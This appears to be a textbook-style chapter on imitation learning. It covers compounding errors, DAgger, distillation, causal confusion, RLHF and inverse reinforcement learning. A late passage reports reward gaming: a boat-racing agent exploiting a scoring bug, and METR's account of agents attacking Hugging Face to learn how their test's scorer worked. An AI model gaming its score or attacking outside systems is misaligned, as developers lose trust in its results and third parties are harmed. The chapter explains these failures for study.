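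This evidence is limited because the board is part of the input and the information could be present without affecting the move. Jiao and colleagues therefore retrained only the final layer, which turns the internal numbers into moves. They used the best moves as targets and trained a separate layer for each concept. On new positions, the share of best moves in the lowest rating band rose from 14.4% to 82.8%, though much of the gain disappeared when they applied a layer to a different concept. Even so, the information needed for stronger play was largely present when the model was playing badly.

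### Sampling an action or taking the likeliest one

A trained policy gives a probability for each action, and the developer has to decide how to choose an action from these probabilities. One option is to sample actions according to their probabilities. If drivers wait 70% of the time, the policy also waits 70% of the time, and it reproduces their variety and their occasional mistakes. Another option is to always take the most likely action. The policy then waits every time and never does what drivers do the other 30% of the time.

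The usual accuracy test gives a higher score for always choosing the most likely action than for sampling actions at their recorded rates. In this example, always waiting matches the recorded choice 70% of the time and sampling only 58% (0.7² + 0.3²), even though sampling reproduces the drivers' behaviour better. *UniMaia* (2026) therefore measures both how often a chess model's most likely move is the human one and how much probability the model gave the human move.

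Developers can also choose something in between by setting a *temperature*, τ (tau). The system then raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and near zero almost all the probability goes to the most likely action.

Maia plays the move it predicts is most likely, so a model trained on players rated 1100 won't necessarily play at a strength of 1100. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues tested several versions of Allie in a study of 7,483 online games. One version sampled its moves, and another played the most likely move with its rating set to 2500. The version that best matched its opponents' strength, with an average gap of 49 rating points, looked ahead for longer where a person would think for longer. Sampling alone matched opponents less well, so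 reproducing how often people play each move did not fully reproduce how well they play.

### How a copy can do better than its demonstrators

Suppose three judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, more often than any single judge. With five judges the figure is 83.7%, and it approaches 100% as the number of judges grows.

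An imitator can be right more often than an average judge. If it learns from thousands of similar cases that judges say "yes" 70% of the time, always giving the most likely answer works like taking a majority vote among thousands of judges. If it instead samples its answers, saying "yes" at random 70% of the time, it is right only as often as an average judge.

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) showed that a copy of just one person can also outperform that person. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had each used questionnaire results to rate how likely 861 psychiatric patients were to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula that predicted the ratings from a weighted sum of 11 questionnaire scores, without using any actual diagnoses.

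The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the actual diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the typical formula. Eighty-six percent of the formulas did better than the psychologist they copied. The result held when Goldberg fitted the formulas on half of the patients and tested them on the other half. When he fitted them on only a tenth of the patients, they still did better in 72% of the comparisons.

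The mathematics shows where the gain comes from:

psychologist's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

formula's accuracy = G × Rₑ

Rₑ (0.46) is the accuracy of the best possible formula of this kind. G (0.68) measures how closely the psychologist's formula agrees with that best one, and Rₛ (0.77) measures how closely the psychologist's ratings follow their own formula. C (0.08) measures any useful judgement that the formula misses. The copy loses that judgement, which adds about 0.05 to the psychologist's accuracy, but avoids the loss of about 0.07 that occurs when tiredness, boredom or distraction makes the ratings depart from the formula.

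Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings gave a correlation of 0.35, and a formula fitted to this average did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so the formula could remove little more.

The improvement for single psychologists was small, and it may be due less to their expertise than Goldberg's title suggests. Dawes (1972) reports in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* that even formulas with random weights beat real judges, as long as each score counts in the right direction. A simple formula developed from actual diagnoses reached 0.44 on Goldberg's patients, well above the typical copy of a psychologist. Copying experts is therefore most useful when outcomes are unknown.

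Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested the majority-vote idea on chess in *Transcendence*. They trained separate models on Lichess games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. The models received the moves as text, with no ratings and no view of the board. At a temperature near zero, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 played at roughly a 1500 rating, above every player they had learned from. The model limited to 1500 did not surpass its players.

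Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting, a copy that samples at the original probabilities can't beat its best demonstrator, because its average result is the average of theirs. Lowering the temperature helps if the demonstrators make different mistakes and the copy is used in situations similar to those in its training. In the chess games, it raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by much more in a few positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play sensibly until they make one bad mistake.

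The explanation for the failure at 1500 is less certain. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a careless player rated 1500, but that more than carelessness separates a player rated 1500 from one rated 2000. They found less variety in the moves of the 1500 dataset, but could measure it only in common positions, mainly at the start and end of games. Three datasets are also too few to show that variety made the difference.

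A copy can improve on its demonstrators by removing their random mistakes. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) describes two other ways. The copy can combine what it learns from specialists who mostly act within their own fields, or it can put together knowledge that no single demonstrator had combined.

A majority vote, like averaging the loan reviewers' estimates, doesn't remove an error that everybody shares. Suppose one detail misleads all three judges in 20% of cases, and in the rest each is right 87.5% of the time, independently of the others. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority is now right in only 76.6% of cases. Even with a thousand such judges, the majority could not be right in more than 80% of cases. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning by Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of them will give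 that information the wrong weight too.

Always choosing the most likely action can make a common error more frequent. Suppose 40% of players make the same tempting but bad capture, while the other 60% divide equally between three good moves. A copy that samples moves in these proportions makes the bad capture 40% of the time, while one that always chooses the most likely move makes it every time.

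## What goes wrong when the copy acts on its own

The accuracy figures for chess models were measured on positions that people reached. When a copy acts on its own, its earlier actions determine which situations it faces next, and some of these may be unlike anything in the recordings.

Suppose a copy of a careful driver steers slightly too far left. After a second, the car is 20 centimetres closer to the kerb than the driver ever went, and the camera shows a view that isn't in any recording. The copy is now more likely to make another error, which takes it further from the recordings. This is *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in the training data and those in which the system is used. Here the copy's own actions cause the shift, so a test on recorded drives won't reveal it. The driver made small errors too, but he corrected them early, so the recordings contain few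 large corrections.

### How small errors add up

Suppose the copy has a 0.001 chance of making an error at each step while it is on course, and a drive lasts 100 steps, or ten seconds at ten steps a second. If the copy recovers at once, each error affects only one step, so a drive loses an average of 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 steps.

Now suppose the copy is lost after its first error. With ε as the chance of an error and H as the horizon, the first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and it costs that step and all the later ones, which is H − t + 1 steps. Adding this up over all the steps gives:

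expected steps lost = Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) × (H − t + 1) ≈ 4.9

About 90% of these drives contain no errors. In the rest, the copy is lost for 51 steps on average, so an evaluator who watches only a few drives could easily miss the problem.

When εH is small, (1 − ε)^(t−1) is close to 1, so the sum is roughly ε × (H + (H − 1) + … + 1), or εH(H + 1)/2. The loss therefore grows with the square of the horizon. If the copy recovers immediately from each mistake, the loss is εH, which grows in proportion to the horizon.

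| Horizon | Steps lost if the copy never recovers | Steps lost if it recovers at once |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| 400 | 70.5 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1.0 |

The squared growth slows in long episodes because a copy can't lose more steps than the episode contains. Many real errors fall between the two extremes. If the copy needs ten steps to recover from an error, it loses about one step per 100-step drive on average.

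### What the theory predicts

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) put a limit on a copy's extra loss. If the copy errs with probability ε in the situations the demonstrator met, and the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, the copy's total loss over H steps exceeds the demonstrator's by at most εH². The limit therefore grows with the square of the number of steps. For the 100-step drive it is 10, about twice the calculated loss, because it holds for every possible task.

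In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) proved that no training method can avoid this growth in general. With N recordings and |S| possible situations, every method falls short of the demonstrator by at least the order of |S|H²/N on some task. This holds even if the demonstrator can give advice while the method practises. In a situation that never came up, the method has no information about what the demonstrator would do or where each action would lead.

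Their result allows the demonstrator to follow a different rule at every step, so what a copy learns about braking at step 10 may not help at step 11. It also assumes that the method has no information about how actions change the situation. Rajaraman and colleagues reduced the growth from H² to H^1.5 for methods that have this information exactly, as from a perfect simulator, and copy a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation.

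A neural network normally uses the same adjustable numbers at every step. Foster and colleagues make use of this sharing in their analysis of behaviour cloning with the log loss. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ:

demonstrator's reward − copy's reward ≤ 8R × log(2|Π| / δ) / n

Here n is the number of recordings, R is the largest possible total reward in an episode, and |Π| is the number of policies the model could represent. The horizon does not appear in the formula.

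The proof counts whole drives instead of steps. The copy and the demonstrator would meet the same situations until the copy first disagrees with the demonstrator, so the chance of a disagreement somewhere in the drive is the same whichever of them is driving. Training on the demonstrator's drives can therefore reduce that chance directly.

Suppose this chance is 2%. If a whole drive earns at most one point, for arriving safely, the copy loses at most 0.02 points on average, whether the drive has 100 steps or 1,000. If every step can earn a point, the maximum average loss grows in proportion to the number of steps, from 2 points for 100 steps to 20 for 1,000.

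This guarantee is consistent with the squared growth. Ross and Bagnell take the chance of error at each step as given, and in the worked example it stays at 0.001 however long the drive is. Foster and colleagues instead bound the chance of any disagreement during the drive. When every step uses the same parameters, this bound depends on the number of recordings, not their length. If each step needs its own rule, log |Π| grows with the horizon, and with a reward at every step the squared growth returns, as Rajaraman and colleagues found.

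The guarantee also requires that the model can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly, which is doubtful when the demonstrator is a person. A driver may respond to a sound that the camera doesn't record, and then the model can't reproduce his decisions from the video. People also act differently in situations that look identical. For such a demonstrator, the bound on the shortfall shrinks only with the square root of the number of recordings. If every step carries a reward, the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of the horizon.

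Foster and colleagues' experiments met the requirement by design, because the demonstrator and the copy were neural networks with the same structure. Copies that controlled a simulated walking figure or played the Atari game BeamRider did not perform noticeably worse in longer episodes. Performance did drop with length when copies had to close brackets in the right order, a task where longer sequences require a more complex policy.

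### Why steering is harder to copy than choosing a move

A copy will almost never choose exactly the same steering angle as a person, though it can choose the same chess move. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) explain in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the log-loss guarantee relies on a kind of exact matching that is out of reach when actions are continuous. They prove that for some tasks, a copy's error in use is exponentially larger than its error on the demonstrator's situations. For example, if a deviation grew by 10% at every step, one millimetre would become almost 14 metres after 100 steps.

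This can happen even when the demonstrator acts smoothly and predictably and the physical system is stable, meaning that the effect of a small push soon dies away. The proof uses two systems that can't be distinguished from the recordings, each with its own demonstrator. Each demonstrator's way of acting keeps its own system steady but would destabilize the other. A copy that follows the demonstrations closely will therefore destabilize one of the systems, and the recordings don't show which one.

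The result covers every method that learns only from demonstrations, provided the finished policy is smooth and either predictable or subject to the same random noise in every situation. It need not apply to more complicated policies. With *action chunking*, for example, the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out before observing the situation again. A *diffusion policy* starts from random numbers and gradually turns them into an action.

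Simchowitz and colleagues tested these options on a simulated task they had built to be hard. Plain cloning drifted badly, a diffusion policy did better, and a diffusion policy with chunks of four or eight actions did better still. But doing nothing eventually beat every trained policy, because the system was stable without control. The task therefore shows that the problem is real but gives little idea of how common it is.

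Simchowitz and colleagues prove that even plain cloning keeps the error under control if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies chunking and deliberately varied data as remedies for the exponential growth in error.

The drawback of chunking is that a car that commits to two seconds of steering can't respond to a cyclist who appears after half a second. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) reports that how long a robot should act before looking again depends strongly on how much history its policy receives. A developer who changes one of these settings therefore has to recheck the other.

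### Asking the demonstrator what to do next

A more direct remedy is to find out what the demonstrator would have done in the situations the copy reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced a method for this called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It has five steps:

1. The demonstrator performs the task, and the developer trains a first policy on the recordings.
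2. That policy performs the task, and the developer records the situations it reaches.
3. The demonstrator labels each of these situations with the correct action.
4. The developer adds the new labels to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on everything.
5. The developer repeats steps 2 to 4 and finally keeps the policy that does best in a separate test.

In the early rounds, the demonstrator can take control some of the time. Otherwise a poor first policy may fill the data with situations that a better one would never reach.

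Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a bad turn sends the kart over the edge. Training plain cloning on more laps by a human player did not reduce the kart's falls, because the laps were all very similar and rarely showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

Each round used one lap, or about 1,000 labels. The game requires five steering decisions a second, so a player who kept pace with it would need about 50 minutes to label 15 rounds. A second test, on the game *Super Mario Bros.*, used 5,000 labels a round for 20 rounds. A planning program supplied these labels, which would have taken a person over five and a half hours at the same rate.

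Labelling would take more work for real driving. At ten decisions a second, one hour of the copy's driving needs 36,000 labels. The person labelling also has to judge the right steering angle for a car that doesn't respond to their steering, which probably makes the labels less reliable. Since the method depends on letting an unfinished copy make mistakes, a developer would also need a simulator or a safety driver who can take over.

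The labels help more when the demonstrator can recover from the copy's mistakes. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. With enough rounds, DAgger's loss exceeds the demonstrator's by at most about uHε, where ε is now the copy's chance of error in the situations it reaches itself. If the driver could return to the middle of the lane within a few steps, u is small and this limit grows in proportion to the horizon H. If one wrong action can send the car off a cliff, u can be as large as H, and the limit again grows with the square of the horizon.

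This is why Rajaraman and colleagues could find tasks where asking for advice doesn't help. Foster and colleagues also find that, under their assumptions, advice has no general advantage over log-loss cloning, but they construct cases where it helps a great deal. In one, the demonstrator's first action is very hard to copy, but the second action can easily correct any mistake in the first.

### Language models as demonstrators

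Language models also create their own situations, because each token they write becomes part of the text they continue. A model that learns only from another model's finished answers gets no practice at continuing after its own mistakes. *On-policy distillation* addresses this much as DAgger does. A *student* model writes an answer, and a *teacher* model, often a stronger one, assesses it token by token.

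*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the standard form, which compares the two models' probabilities for the next token at every point in the student's text. A simpler version looks only at the token the student wrote:

feedback = log q(token) − log p(token)

Here p is the student's probability for that token and q is the teacher's. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the feedback is −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher instead gives it 0.8, the feedback is +0.47. The feedback works like a reward, but it measures agreement with the teacher, so the method is still a form of imitation.

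*Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026) applies this formula, from Lu and Thinking Machines Lab (2025), to conversation. After each update, the student holds new conversations and the unchanged teacher assesses them. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (2026) applies the approach to driving and uses the formula as a comparison method. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) moves distillation to an earlier stage of training, where the student continues ordinary texts and the teacher assesses the student's 16 most likely next tokens.

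The version in *JustOPD* (2026) for teachers that return only text is especially close to DAgger. At every point in the student's answer, the teacher supplies the token it would have written, and the student trains with the log loss to predict those tokens. The main difference is that each round uses only new data, whereas DAgger also keeps the data from earlier rounds.

In *ActionOPD* (2026), the teacher labels whole actions, such as a request to a piece of software or a message to the user, instead of individual tokens. Training raised every tested student model's average score across four benchmarks, by 3.3 to 6.9 percentage points. These results were only competitive with token-by-token distillation, but the method also works with teachers whose token probabilities are unavailable.

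A model used as the teacher can label thousands of situations without taking anyone's time, which removes DAgger's main practical drawback. But the student then copies that model, including its errors. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) finds a related problem in systems that show the teacher written feedback on the student's answer. The student can pick up teacher preferences unrelated to the feedback, while much of the feedback goes unused. A developer who wants to copy a particular person can use a model as the teacher only if it already predicts that person well.

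### Braking because the brake light is on

A copy can also fail because it has learned to treat something that merely accompanies the demonstrator's action, such as the brake light on the dashboard, as the reason for that action. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine studied this problem, known as *causal confusion*, in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019).

Suppose a driver brakes once in a drive of 200 steps, from step 101 to step 120, and the light shows whether he was braking one step earlier. The rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong at step 101, when he starts braking, and at step 121, when he has just stopped braking. It is right at the other 198 steps, which makes it 99% accurate on the recording. When a copy that follows this rule drives on its own, the light is off at the start, so the copy never brakes and the light never comes on.

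De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to the input in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. In the games, they drew it as a small number in a corner of the screen. All the copies predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on new recordings, but those that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or failed completely. In Pong, adding the number improved the copy's predictions but lowered its score.

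A record of the recent past can have the same effect, because it often reveals what the driver just did. De Haan and colleagues reproduce the following results from a test that Dequan Wang's group ran in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Both copies had the same design, but only one received the car's past positions.

| Measure | With past positions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recorded drives (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
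| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Collision counts varied a lot between runs, but all three driving measures show the same pattern. The chess models that gained accuracy from earlier moves were predicting moves in games that people had played. The driving copy with past positions also did better on recordings, so better accuracy on recorded behaviour doesn't show that a copy will act better on its own.

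### Attempts to remove the wrong cue

De Haan and colleagues looked for the misleading inputs by training one network with different inputs hidden at random, then testing which combination worked best. One test was to let the copy perform the task and look at its total score, which is a limited use of outcomes. In the two control tasks, this almost closed the gap after tens of attempts.

The other way was to ask the expert about situations where the copy's action depended on which inputs were hidden. In the control tasks, this took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds of labels to reach similar scores in one task and tens of thousands in the other. DAgger can also correct a copy that relies on the wrong cue, because the expert says "brake" in situations where the copy hasn't braked and the light is off. But in the Atari games, asking the expert didn't work.

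The approach works best when each input describes a separate thing. Its performance fell when de Haan and colleagues mixed the inputs together. They tested it only in artificial tasks where they had added the misleading input themselves. Real camera images are harder to handle because nobody knows in advance which parts are misleading.

*Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes two other remedies. A developer can hide the car's past positions in half of the training examples, or add a penalty that discourages the model from relying on past actions. De Haan and colleagues found that random hiding alone helped in some tasks but worked less well than combining it with a search for the right inputs.

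*BPP* (2026) gives a robot's policy only a few key images from the past. It warns that a long history gives the model more chances to pick up irrelevant patterns, even if that history leaves out past actions. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) does almost the opposite. It trains the policy to predict its past actions as well as the next one, so that the policy keeps information from the history that it might otherwise lose.

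*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* reports that most imitation policies still use no history or only one or two images, and attributes this to causal confusion. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, question how general the problem is. They trained close to 200 policies, varying the amount of history, the amount of data and the network design. Longer histories hurt performance mainly when there were few demonstrations or the network design was unsuitable.

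In one task, the robot had to push a block to the centre and later return it to where it had started. With little training data, policies with long histories did worse than those with short ones, although the task requires memory. The long-history policies usually failed at pushing the block, but when they managed it, they mostly remembered the right place. Training one policy on a mixture of short and long histories raised success 1.25 to 2 times over the best ordinary long-history training when data were scarce.

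Agarwal and colleagues suspect that policies with long histories fit the few available demonstrations too closely and then drift when they act on their own. They note that nobody has rigorously established how much causal confusion affects diffusion policies. The experiments with an added cue show that causal confusion occurs, but a robot that gets worse with more history may just need more demonstrations.

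### Finding the cause of a failure

Accumulating errors, wrong cues and missing data can all make the car leave the road, but they need different remedies. The following tests help tell them apart.

| Test | Accumulating errors | Wrong cue | Missing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look at what happens just before the failure | A small deviation grows over many steps | The copy fails to start or stop an action | The copy meets a situation that the recordings lack |
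| Return the copy to the normal course every few seconds | Most failures disappear | Failures continue | The same situation still causes failures |
| Hide the suspected input and retrain | Little changes | Prediction may get worse, but the copy acts better | Little changes |
| Add more ordinary demonstrations | Helps only if they make errors rarer or show recoveries | Often helps slowly or not at all | Doesn't help |

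The evaluator can also edit the suspected cue directly. If switching on the brake light in a recorded image makes the copy brake on an empty road, the light influences its decision. To check for accumulating errors, the evaluator can move the car 10, 20 and 40 centimetres off course in a simulator and measure how often it returns.

A failure may have more than one cause. The racing kart fell because small errors added up and because the recorded laps hardly ever showed how to get back to the middle of the track. Labels from the demonstrator addressed both problems.

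Missing data can be easier to recognise when the copy keeps failing in the same way. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the copy trained by plain cloning often stood against an obstacle without jumping. The planning program that supplied the demonstrations always jumped from well before the obstacle, so its games never showed how to get out of that position, and adding more of them didn't help. An evaluator could confirm the cause by starting the copy next to an obstacle and counting how many recordings include that position.

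## Training on outcomes instead of decisions

The *Super Mario Bros.* imitator that got stuck against an obstacle had no recordings of how to get away from it. It could have learned from its own attempts if it had sometimes jumped by chance and received a higher score for covering more distance. Learning from outcomes always requires a score and usually requires a system that can practise.

### Whose actions count, and how much

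Both methods improve a policy by repeatedly making small changes to its adjustable numbers. The expression ∇log π(a|s) stands for the change that most quickly raises the log-probability of action a in situation s. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, set out the two training signals for language models, and the same formulas apply to other policies:

imitation update = average of ∇log π(a|s) over what people did

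basic reinforcement-learning update = average of R × ∇log π(a|s) over what the system did

Imitation trains a system on people's actions, all weighted equally, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own actions, each weighted by its reward.

Suppose drivers wait for a cyclist at a junction 70% of the time. Waiting always earns one point, while going earns one point half the time and nothing otherwise. If the policy waits with probability p and its only adjustable number is the log-odds of waiting, the imitation update is 0.7 − p and the reinforcement-learning update is p(1 − p) × 0.5.

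| Current probability of waiting | Imitation update | Reinforcement-learning update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +0.69 | +0.005 |
| 0.50 | +0.20 | +0.125 |
| 0.70 | 0 | +0.105 |
| 0.99 | −0.29 | +0.005 |

Imitation stops changing the policy once the policy waits as often as the drivers do. Reinforcement learning keeps raising the probability of waiting towards 1, because waiting scores better. But it learns very slowly when the policy rarely tries waiting.

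Wu and colleagues also rewrite imitation as a kind of reinforcement learning. The system earns one point for producing exactly the expert's answer and nothing otherwise, and each point is multiplied by 1/π, where π is the system's probability of giving that answer. If that probability is 1%, the system gives the expert's answer about once in 100 attempts, and each success is worth 100 points.

They attribute imitation's weak performance on new problems to this multiplier, and cancel it by multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability. On five mathematics benchmarks, the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.9% before training, 18.0% after ordinary imitation and 31.6% after the modified version.

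The modification suits problems with one right answer better than it suits copying people. In the junction example, the modified update is 0.4p(1 − p), which is positive until the policy always waits. The drivers waited 70% of the time, but the policy would learn to wait 100% of the time without any information about which action was better.

### Copying only the successes

A developer can also use outcomes to choose which demonstrations to imitate, discarding those that ended badly. In 100 recorded cases at the junction, all 70 decisions to wait succeed, and so do 15 of the 30 decisions to go. A model trained to imitate these 85 successful decisions waits 82% of the time.

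*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes training only on successes as a form of reward-weighted fine-tuning, and names STaR, ReST and ReST-EM as methods that apply it to a language model's answers. If the junction copy makes its own attempts and the developer again trains it only on the successes, it waits 90% of the time after one round and 95% after two. Training on the system's own successes gives the same update as basic reinforcement learning with scores of zero and one, apart from the size of the step. The system is then learning from outcomes, even though the training program still uses the successes as examples to copy.

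*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a proof that copying successes raises a lower limit on the success rate. The proof first writes the new policy's success rate as an average over old attempts:

success rate = average of [π(attempt) / π₀(attempt)] × (1 if it succeeded, 0 if not)

Here π₀ is the policy that made the attempts. The proof replaces the ratio, u, with 1 + log u, which is never larger than u. Maximising the resulting expression is the same as imitating the successful attempts.

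At the junction, the drivers succeed 85% of the time. The copy that waits 82% of the time has a guaranteed success rate of 88% and an actual rate of 91%. Always waiting would succeed every time, but one round of copying does not reach that rate because it maximises the guaranteed rate instead of the actual one.

Discarding failures makes training more stable. Training a model to make failed actions less likely can ruin it, because the logarithm of a probability can fall without limit. But without the failures, the system learns less about what to avoid. Filtering also keeps lucky mistakes, such as every recording of the driver who brakes late but has never crashed.

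### Training on people's ratings

Developers of chatbots often fit a reward to people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the model to raise it. The usual formula for the choices is:

probability of preferring answer 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If the first answer's reward is one point higher, people should prefer it about 73% of the time. This looks like learning from outcomes, but Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, interpret it as imitation of the answers people chose. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their argument has four steps:

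1. Define a policy that multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^r, then rescales the results to add up to one.
2. Train this policy by behaviour cloning on the chosen answers. The loss contains a sum over every possible answer, which is too large to compute.
3. Replace that sum with one over the two answers the person compared. The loss then becomes identical to the ordinary loss for fitting a reward to people's choices.
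4. Train a separate model to match the policy from step 1. With a suitable weight on staying close to the starting model, this is the reinforcement-learning stage.

The mathematics is sound, but step 3 is a drastic simplification. The chosen answers also typically come from the model, so the method imitates a selection of the model's own output rather than what a person would have written, and in this respect it is more like copying successes than copying people.

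According to Xiao and colleagues, ordinary imitation and training on ratings would reach the same policy with complete data and unlimited computation. In practice, imitation heavily penalises a model for missing any kind of chosen answer, so the model spreads probability widely. The reinforcement-learning stage penalises it more for producing answers that the target policy rarely gives, which leads it to concentrate on a few highly rated kinds.

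The following table places these methods by the two differences.

| Method | Whose actions | Weight of each action |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | People's | Always 1 |
| Copying people's successes | People's | 1 for a success, 0 for a failure |
| Copying the system's successes | The system's | 1 for a success, 0 for a failure |
| On-policy distillation | The system's | Agreement with the teacher |
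| Training on ratings | The system's | Reward fitted to people's choices |
| Training on measured results | The system's | The measured result |

### Scores from measured results

A developer can score a loan by whether the borrower repaid it, or a program by whether it passes a test, but many tasks have no such measure. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that users' feedback may be sparse, inconsistent or costly, and that in safety-critical work it may be impossible to establish the correct evaluation.

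Even a good measure of the outcome is often available only after many actions. The turn at the junction has 200 actions and might receive a single score at the end. Developers usually subtract the average score from each turn's score, so that training makes the actions in a worse-than-average turn less likely. The basic update does this to all 200 actions, even if only one was bad. The system needs many turns to distinguish the bad action from the others.

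Success can also be too rare to learn from. If a system succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, nearly all its attempts score zero and tell it nothing about what to do differently. There is also a 37% chance that it makes 10,000 attempts without a single success. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests starting with easier tasks and making them gradually harder. Another remedy it describes is *reward shaping*, which adds intermediate rewards. A badly chosen intermediate reward can change which behaviour scores best, but Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that this cannot happen if the reward has this form:

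new reward = original reward + γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

Φ (phi) measures progress, and γ (gamma) sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. In the example of the litter-collecting robot that throws litter back so that it can collect it again, suppose Φ is the number of pieces in its bin and γ is 1. Shaping then adds a point when the robot puts a piece in and subtracts one when it throws the piece back, so these points cancel out. But the robot still gets the original point each time it collects the piece, so it gets as much reward from the trick as it did without shaping. To stop the trick, the developer has to change the original reward, for instance by counting only the litter in the bin at the end.

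The litter trick is *gaming*, which means raising the score without doing what the developer wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention a system playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners that found a bug giving it a high score for crashing round in circles, and never finished the course. More recently, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face mainly to understand how the scorer in their test worked.

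Reinforcement learning can make a rare error common. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 triggers an error in the scoring program and earns 100 points, while every other attempt earns one point. The update towards triggering the error is 0.001 × 0.999 × 99, or about 0.1. That is nearly as large as the update towards waiting when the junction policy waits 70% of the time. A system that imitates people who never trigger the error instead gets a small update away from it.

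Developers of language models limit gaming by penalising departures from the starting model. With a penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of an action by e^(d/β), where d is the action's advantage in reward. For the scoring error, d is 99, and the final policy triggers the error 95% of the time if β is 10 and 12% of the time if β is 20. But a β of 20 also raises the odds of an approach that is really one point better by only 5%. The penalty holds back real improvements as well as exploitation of scoring errors, so developers also have to correct the score when they find a fault.

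### Inferring the aim from behaviour

When nobody can write down a good score, a developer can try to infer one from what people do. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did this for drivers' choice of route. Their formula, for cases where each action has a predictable result, is:

P(route) = e^(θ · f) / Z

Here f lists the features of a route, such as its length and number of turns, and θ (theta) gives each feature's weight, which is a reward or a penalty. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. Z is the sum of e^(θ · f) over all the routes, so that the probabilities add up to one. Drivers are more likely to take better routes, but they sometimes take worse ones.

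Suppose drivers can choose between a route that takes 10 minutes with three right turns and one that takes 14 minutes with none. If 80% take the shorter route, its reward must be higher by log(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. We still can't tell what the drivers care about, because different preferences predict exactly the same 80%. Perhaps right turns don't matter to them and each minute lowers the reward by 0.35, or perhaps each turn and each minute lowers it by 1.39.

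A different choice can separate them. Suppose that when two routes take equally long, 60% of the drivers avoid the one with an extra right turn. The penalty for a right turn is then log(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41, and the first choice implies a penalty of 0.65 per minute. These drivers therefore treat a right turn as about 37 extra seconds of driving. The model can now predict choices they never made. For example, it predicts that 62% of them would prefer 18 minutes with two right turns to 20 minutes with none.

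Training compares the average features of the drivers' routes with those of the routes the model predicts. If the model predicts too many right turns, training lowers the reward for right turns, and it stops when the averages match. Many sets of probabilities would match them. The maximum-entropy rule picks the one that adds no further preferences, so routes with equal rewards get equal probabilities. Some earlier methods gave such routes unequal probabilities. For example, if two of three equally good routes share their first road, a method that models each junction separately can give those two 25% each and the third 50%.

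Ziebart and colleagues recorded more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks. They trained their model on a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the other 7,403. On average, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route. The strongest earlier method they tested reached 77.7%, so the new formula improved on it only slightly.

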